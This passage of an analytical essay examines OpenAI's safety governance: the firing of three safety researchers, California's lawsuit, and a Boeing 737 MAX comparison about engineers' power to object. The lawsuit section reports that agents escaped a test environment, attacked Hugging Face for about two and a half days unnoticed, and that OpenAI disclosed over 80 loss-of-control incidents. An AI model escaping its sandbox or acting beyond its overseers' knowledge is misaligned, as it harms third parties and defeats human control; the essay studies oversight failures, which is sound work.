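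The exact numbers are invented, but the second kind of pause would be more informative. For example, OpenAI might delay a launch for a month over a fault that no customer would notice and no journalist was asking about. Outsiders might never hear of such a delay unless the company disclosed it.

It would also help to know who made the decisions in August and September, because that would suggest how OpenAI will behave next time. OpenAI has presented them as company decisions. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended them, the board committee may have insisted on them, or Altman may have made them alone after reading the news.

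The three episodes count against the strongest criticism of the merger, that a safety organization under a research executive could never stop anything. They show less about cases where the evidence is weaker and the person who objects has to persuade managers who aren't already frightened.

### Three dismissals in October

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent review of it. According to the three, Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that more than a thousand staff at AI companies had signed an open letter in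 July that used the term.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of them says happened. Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

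Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies it and calls the dismissals pretextual. In a letter published on October 8, the three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to keep working with outside assessors.

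OpenAI rejects their account, saying a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

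Both accounts leave gaps. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, perhaps to protect the people involved or its own legal position. The three are defending their reputations and didn't answer NPR's interview requests, and METR declined to comment. OpenAI's phrase about going "beyond" the work with outside evaluators suggests that this work was part of the complaint, which partly fits Korbak and Balesni's account. But a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

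The three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though with a narrower scope than METR had wanted. The agreement shows that OpenAI still accepts outside assessors, but not whether employees now feel free to talk to them.

### Why the reasons matter to those who stay

OpenAI could be entirely in the right and still hear less from its staff, because a colleague doesn't have to believe the three researchers to become more careful. Suppose an engineer had thought that raising a serious objection carried a 1 percent risk of losing her job, but would put the risk at 10 percent if OpenAI fired the three for their views. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it did, her estimate rises to 3.25 percent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1), more than three times what it was.

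A company can limit the damage by keeping the people an employee has criticized out of the decision to fire that employee. For example, before the company dismisses any safety researcher, an independent director could read the evidence and tell the rest of the safety staff whether it supports the stated reason, without having to disclose the details. The employee should also get the reasons in writing, because it is hard to answer an accusation made only by phone.

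A separate reporting line for safety would not obviously have protected Korbak. By his account, the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. But she reports through research, so this case is not evidence of how a head of safety who answered to the board would have acted. Someone in that position might have defended him or been just as strict about confidential information.

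California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't list outside research groups among the protected recipients, so a researcher who gives METR information she wasn't authorized to share may have much less protection than one who reports to the state. Companies that invite outside assessors in therefore have a reason to put in writing what staff may tell them.

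### What California alleges

In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, but his allegations about particular failures are more useful. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its experimental models, knew these models were dangerous, and tested them in an environment they could escape. He also alleges that it failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards were insufficient.

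According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses the company of never implementing the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If the state proves this, people at OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, but didn't know it was happening.

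A court would learn more from evidence about staffing than from a general claim about a bad internal culture. Such a claim is hard to prove or disprove, and it could be made against almost any company that ships quickly. Evidence about staffing could show how many people were responsible for watching the agents that weekend, whether they had time to read the alerts, and whether any of them could have ended the test without asking a research manager. It could also show whether anyone had asked for more staff and been refused.

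The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure also doesn't show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more of them. If courts and reporters treat each disclosure as an admission of guilt, other companies will have a reason to look less hard.

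OpenAI says the suit singles it out and that it has cooperated with the attorney general's office. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

California's most important request is for an injunction, which could give a judge a say in how OpenAI trains its models. No safety researcher at the company has a right to such a say. The financial penalties may matter less. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

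### Boeing's certifying engineers

The aircraft manufacturer Boeing is an example of a company whose own staff do have a decision right. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of that work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing selected the engineers and its managers supervised them. By the late 2010s, the Boeing unit working under this authorization had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40 staff.

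A member of this unit who thought a design broke the rules could refuse to approve it, and Boeing needed that approval. Like embedded safety staff, the members were close to the work, but they also had legal authority.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found, in its final report of September 2020, that years before the crashes a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Several unit members knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence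 that they told the FAA.

The committee also reported on a 2016 Boeing survey of unit members. Of those who responded, 39 percent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. If the two answers were unrelated, about 11 percent of respondents both felt pressure and feared reporting it (0.39 × 0.29). The answers were probably related, so the true share could be anywhere up to 29 percent.

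The survey measured perceived pressure and doesn't connect it with any particular decision about the 737 MAX. Other failures also contributed to the crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Still, if more than a quarter of a company's certifying engineers are afraid to report pressure, their decision right is weaker than it looks.

In response to the crashes, Boeing announced in September 2019 that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer instead of to the business leaders of their programs. It also created a safety organization whose tasks included investigating undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual unit members and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. Congress also ordered an expert panel to review how Boeing and similar manufacturers used their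 certification powers.

The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its findings in February 2024. It concluded that Boeing's restructuring of reporting lines had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

The panel also found a gap between how senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture. Employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, and many didn't know which channel to use. By then Boeing had spent more than four years on reforms. The panel studied culture and procedures, so it couldn't measure whether the new reporting lines had made Boeing's aircraft safer.

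The Boeing case weakens the claim that decision rights matter more than the organization chart. The engineers had the right to withhold approval, but many were afraid of the managers who controlled their careers. They needed protection to use that right, and their protection depended partly on whom they reported to. The organization chart matters here mostly because it determines who decides people's pay, and less because it determines where they sit.

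Boeing changed its reporting lines, but its engineers still feared retaliation, so changing reporting lines may not be enough to protect people who object. Boeing's engineers also had a regulator, which eventually grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A safety researcher at an AI company who refuses to approve a model usually has only her employer's promise not to punish her. To make that promise believable, the company would have to keep the head of research from ranking her for raises, promotions and layoffs, including layoffs that follow an expensive delay.
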